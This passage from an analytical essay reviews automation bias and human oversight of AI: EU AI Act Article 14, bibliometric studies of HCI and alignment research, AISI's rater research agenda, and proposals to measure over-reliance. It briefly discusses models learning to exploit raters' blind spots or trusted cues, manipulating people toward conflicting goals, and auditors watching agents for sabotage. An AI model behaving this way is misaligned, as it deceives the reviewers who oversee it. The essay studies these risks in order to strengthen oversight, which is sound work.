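Anyone enforcing Article 14 would have to decide what counts as proof. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and no one can tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look for signs of inattention in records such as the time spent on each decision.

Overseers also need a standard to judge the output by. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring system will select people from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which falls short of the promised 80%. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an employer might reasonably consider the result fair. EU discrimination law doesn't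 bind judges to the provider's figure either.

Technical standards were supposed to settle such questions. In 2025 Laux and Ruschemeier found no published standard that explained how to make overseers aware of the bias, and the 2026 amendment confirms that standards were delayed. The amendment leaves the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the oversight rules. National authorities also offer guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from the Spanish agency AESIA. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as evidence accumulates. They think every oversight arrangement would ideally be tested, but doubt that legislators will require anything so expensive.

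*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 does not acknowledge that more capable systems are harder to supervise. This is too harsh, because Article 14 explicitly mentions over-reliance. But it ties the strength of oversight to risk, autonomy and context, and does not require stronger measures as a system becomes more accurate, which is when people tend to miss a larger share of its errors.

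By the definitions used here, the drafters took up the finding that people over-rely on machines, since it shaped a clause of the law. They overlooked much of what researchers had learned about remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded by 2010 that training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, but the clause on automation bias requires only awareness. The word "effectively" in the first paragraph allows courts and standards bodies to demand more.

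Airports must show their baggage screeners fictitious weapons, which is a precedent for a stricter rule on human oversight. A regulator could require deployers to plant known errors in the same way and report how many the overseers caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. This need not be expensive, because a small test can reveal a serious problem. If an overseer caught 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 28% and 54%. A tester could check for discrimination without knowing the right decision, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in gender and seeing whether the outcome changes.

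## How ideas pass between the two fields

EU law mentions automation bias in one clause, and there is little record of how the phrase got there. Findings about human reviewers can reach alignment researchers in more ordinary ways, through citations, conferences, job changes and shared funders. Official documents also spread terms to people who read neither literature. Nobody seems to have measured how much research on trust calibration reaches alignment by any of these routes. The nearest evidence comes from studies of neighbouring fields.

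### Counting citations and co-authors

In *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, Chen (2024) examined who cites research from three leading HCI conferences, CHI, UIST and CSCW. Chen took papers published between 2010 and 2020, collected their citations in January 2023, and counted a citation as outside HCI if its venue was not on a list of about 40 core HCI conferences and journals. For all three conferences, newer papers received a smaller share of their citations from outside HCI. Older papers have had longer to reach other fields, but the share still declined when Chen counted only the citations that papers received in their first five years.

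The share of citations from other fields can fall even as their number rises. If outside citations rise from 50 to 60 a year while inside citations rise from 50 to 90, the outside share drops from 50% to 40%. Chen accepts that HCI venues may simply have grown faster than others. The data stop a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, before most of the experiments in which people judged language models' answers. They also leave out the journal *Human Factors*, which published Lee and See's definitions of trust and Parasuraman and Manzey's review of complacency.

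Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors from the same group, safety or ethics. The paper uses this share to measure homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself.

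The paper also gives separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. All three figures fit together if, for every ten links between the groups, there are about 28 within safety and 21 within ethics:

(28 + 21) / (28 + 21 + 10) = 83%

The two groups are similar in size, so about half the links would have stayed within a group if authors had ignored field when choosing collaborators. The separation is real, but the calculation has no category for authors who work on both subjects, the people most likely to carry ideas between the fields. They make up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, and Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned them to one of the two groups.

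Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would appear however the authors were divided.

Neither study measures the flow of ideas from trust calibration to alignment. Chen does not separate alignment papers from other outside work, and none of the 12 conferences Roytburg and Miller studied is an HCI conference. Co-authorship can also miss influence, since researchers can use a finding without working with the person who made it.

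*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how far the content of each of 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to connect the two fields' problems while also addressing their disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, and most papers on a narrow technical question would have no reason to mention it. They warn that when communities share venues without engaging, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them.

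A researcher could test this directly by taking alignment papers in which people judge AI output, searching their references for work on trust calibration, and reading the methods to see whether that work changed anything. The search would have to include company web pages, because a survey of conference papers would miss work like Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, which the company published in a post.

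### Why alignment researchers borrow so little

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who co-wrote the decision-theoretic framework for reliance described earlier, offered one explanation on a statistics blog in 2024. She thinks HCI could help alignment considerably, but not in the way machine-learning researchers expect. She compares HCI's role to that of a consulting statistician. A team asks the statistician for a technique to extract an answer from its data, and the most useful reply may be that the team collected the wrong data.

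In RLHF, raters choose the "most helpful" of several answers under loose instructions. An HCI researcher could improve the interface they use. But Hullman suspects that psychophysics, which studies how people respond to stimuli, and decision science are more useful for understanding such choices, and that machine-learning researchers could probably work out the rest themselves. HCI adds the habit of finding out what different groups of people need before building anything. If developers took this seriously, they would have to rethink public-facing models from the beginning.

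Alignment researchers have little incentive to accept help from human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers, because collaboration across disciplines is slow and machine learning moves quickly. Hullman therefore says it is up to HCI researchers to learn enough machine learning to show that their suggestions help, and to publish where machine-learning researchers will read them.

This explains why alignment researchers have not redesigned their methods around users, but it does not explain as well why they missed findings they could easily have used. Researchers can report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers without adopting a new objective, yet Bowman and colleagues cited Bansal's study and did not do this in their main results. The Google DeepMind project, a collaboration that used HCI research from the start, kept the ordinary objective of more accurate ratings and still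 benefited from earlier results on over-reliance. HCI has more to offer within alignment's existing aims than Hullman allows.

Others in HCI make a harsher complaint. A paper quoted in the discussion under Hullman's post says that researchers have spent over 40 years aligning technologies to people, and that alignment should draw on their work instead of reinventing it under new names. It ends, "Perhaps we don't need the word 'alignment' at all." The paper lists questions that this older research has studied, such as whose wishes count, how designers can learn them, and how stable they are, and alignment researchers ask these questions too. But the list doesn't include the part of alignment that seems to have no earlier equivalent, where a model learns from its reviewers' approval which mistakes they fail to notice.

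A reader familiar with alignment research replied that the interface is only one of many places where an advanced AI could fail. The reader could not see how better interface design would help if training produced a system clever enough to manipulate people in pursuit of a goal that conflicts with human goals. Hullman answered that HCI covers far more than the final layer of a product, but did not claim that it would solve such technical problems.

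The danger begins in training, and no screen layout will stop training from producing a bad goal. But when a system succeeds in manipulating people, it is because someone misjudged it, and what that person sees affects their judgement. DeepMind's raters did better when they saw only quoted evidence than when they also saw the AI's verdict. It is not known whether this would still be true if the AI chose its quotations to mislead, so HCI researchers can't yet promise that their remedies work in the case that worries alignment researchers most.

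Another commenter said that when product teams at large companies tell users to verify an AI's output, users soon ignore the advice, and asked how a design could get them to check. Hullman doubted that a provider could achieve much if users had no incentive to verify. Trust-calibration research has partial answers. Skitka's "Verify" prompts failed, but Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced over-reliance by offering a 50-cent bonus or by making errors easier to see. Nobody mentioned these findings, though the discussion was about HCI's value to AI.

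### Workshops, jobs and grants

Some researchers have tried to bring the fields together by widening the definition of alignment. In 2024 Hua Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers from HCI, language processing and machine learning, and proposed the term "bidirectional human-AI alignment". It covers both fitting AI to what people want, which is the usual meaning of alignment, and helping people to understand AI, judge it critically and adapt to it, which includes trust calibration. The group later ran a workshop on the idea at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, roughly as Hullman had recommended. The shared term makes the older research easier to find, but designers still need to know particular results, such as which remedies failed and under what conditions.

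People also carry ideas when they change jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote a 2019 essay with Amanda Askell calling for social scientists to work on AI safety, later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI funds outside research on alignment, and according to the cognitive-science part of its agenda, the essay inspired its questions about raters.

AISI treats rater error as a problem of designing good rules for fallible people. It assumes that the model knows more than its raters, and that someone could in principle establish the quality of its outputs even if the raters can't see it. It then asks how to arrange the raters so that they still train the model towards good outputs. Developers might give confident ratings more weight, pool several people's judgements, let raters discuss a case first, or give them more time. Carro's debate experiment has since supported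 confidence-weighted voting, but not discussion.

Another question is whether raters can judge an AI's trustworthiness from surface features. AISI observes that people can judge human experts this way, from cues such as tone, confidence and crispness. But crowdworkers in Hosking's study missed more factual errors when an answer was assertive, and a model trained on raters' approval could learn to produce whichever cues they trusted.

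The questions in AISI's agenda draw mostly on research on debate and the psychology of judgement, including studies of how groups combine opinions, how long people should think about a choice, and how well they ask questions. The research on AI assistance is mainly Bridgers's work at DeepMind, which AISI recommends to applicants. The agenda doesn't cite the studies of cockpits and baggage screening, even where they are most relevant. One part of it covers people who audit AI agents for sabotage. AISI points out that nearly everything these auditors see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and asks researchers to measure the problem and look for remedies. Mackworth's rest breaks and the fake images of guns that airports show their screeners would be obvious places to start, but the agenda mentions neither.

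Findings also get lost within alignment research. AISI notes that more recent human debate experiments, such as Michael and colleagues', have not used the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues introduced, and asks for experiments to test whether its benefit can be reproduced. Distance between disciplines can't explain that omission. The pace of research and the cost of running experiments with people may explain why findings get lost both within alignment research and between the two fields.

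Human-factors ideas have begun to reach research in which the reviewer is a model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that look for security flaws rely too much on a scanning program's reports that code is safe. It takes the distinction between omission and commission errors from the earlier research, as well as cognitive forcing, which one of its interventions adapts by having the model commit to an answer first. The question will matter more as companies hand reviewing to AI. OpenAI has done so with code and Anthropic with permission prompts.

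### Naming over-reliance as a risk

Developers' documents have mentioned over-reliance for years. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks published in March 2023, had a section on it. OpenAI warned that users might stop looking for errors as they came to trust the model, and that false statements could become more dangerous as the model became more truthful. It also said early studies suggested that the model's cautious manner might encourage over-reliance, because users came to trust the caution. These ideas are familiar from research on complacency, but the section gave no figure for how often people accepted GPT-4's mistakes.

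The meaning of the term then widened. In August 2024, the system card for GPT-4o discussed "emotional reliance", after some testers had spoken to the voice model as though they had formed a bond with it. In October 2025, OpenAI began to report scores for this risk, based on grading the model's replies in conversations that suggest unhealthy attachment. These scores measure how the model behaves, so a model could score perfectly even if its users accepted most of its factual errors.

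Companies also set rules for how a model should treat reliance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson. This rule is sensible for dependence that people choose, but it does little for a reviewer who endorses relying on the model because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

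The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the risks covered by 12 developers' safety frameworks, and over-reliance is not among them. These frameworks set out what a company will do if a model crosses a danger threshold, and most cover weapons and cyberattacks. The closest entries to over-reliance are manipulation, in the frameworks of Google, NVIDIA and G42, and harm from ordinary use, in Cohere's. The frameworks concern severe harm, so their drafters may have thought over-reliance too mild to include. But companies apply these frameworks by having people judge test results, increasingly with AI assistance, and people who over-rely on that assistance could miss any of the listed risks.

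The international report does discuss the risk elsewhere. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, it warns under the heading of human autonomy that people may rely on AI outputs even when those outputs are wrong. It also cites a study in which clinicians' detection of tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI. The detection rate actually fell by six percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, which is a drop of about a fifth. The researchers measured this in procedures done without AI, so it is evidence for Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use. The study did not address how often clinicians accept an AI's errors.

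Companies outside the AI industry often name no AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 AI risks, including over-reliance. They counted any statement that recognised a risk, even if the company described no response. They found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks, and estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 did the same. Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements, and over-reliance was not one of them. These figures measure disclosure, and a company may manage a risk without disclosing it. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers that were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it.

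### Measuring reliance on a chatbot

Developers could say that they don't know how to measure over-reliance on a chatbot, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) agree in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the standard methods suit chatbots poorly. The paper's 17 authors include HCI researchers and staff of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, so people from both fields worked on it together.

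In the usual experiment, a person receives one piece of advice and accepts or rejects it. A long conversation may not include a clear decision like this. A user might reject a chatbot's recommendation but adopt its framing of the problem, or keep two paragraphs of a draft and rewrite the third. Answers can also be partly right, and a request for career advice may have no right answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several alternative ways to measure reliance on a model. For writing, researchers could measure how much of the model's text remains in the final version, by counting the changes or comparing meanings sentence by sentence. For long conversations, they could track whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. They could also record whether people open the sources or ask follow-up questions. These measures show how much people rely on the model, but not whether they should.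 Someone may keep 95% of a draft because they over-relied on the model or because the draft was good.

To judge that, the paper suggests looking at outcomes. Over-reliance would mean relying on the model and failing to reach the desired outcome, and under-reliance would mean failing without the model when success required its help. This extends the idea to tasks with no answer key, but Fok and Weld's objection to the ordinary definition also applies here, since following a model that is usually right would count as over-reliance whenever it happened to be wrong. Outcomes also take time to appear, and some never do. For example, a programmer who unknowingly ships code with a security flaw would believe they had achieved their goal.

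Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for over-reliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Three language models labelled 1,339 incidents, and an incident counted only if all three labelled it as a case of people relying on an AI without adequate checking. Such cases have grown in number as AI has spread, but have remained a steady share of all reported incidents. Since nobody reports the times when reliance went well, these counts can't give a rate of over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that direct evidence of harm from relying on language models is still limited, and attribute this partly to the lack of good measures.

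The most useful proposal for alignment, and the most traditional, is to plant errors in a model's answers, observe whether people check them, and plot how often people rely on answers of different accuracy. A developer could do this with each new model and publish the over-reliance rate in its system card. Methods for doing this with factual questions and code with known answers have existed for years, so the difficulty of measuring open-ended conversation doesn't justify omitting the rate.
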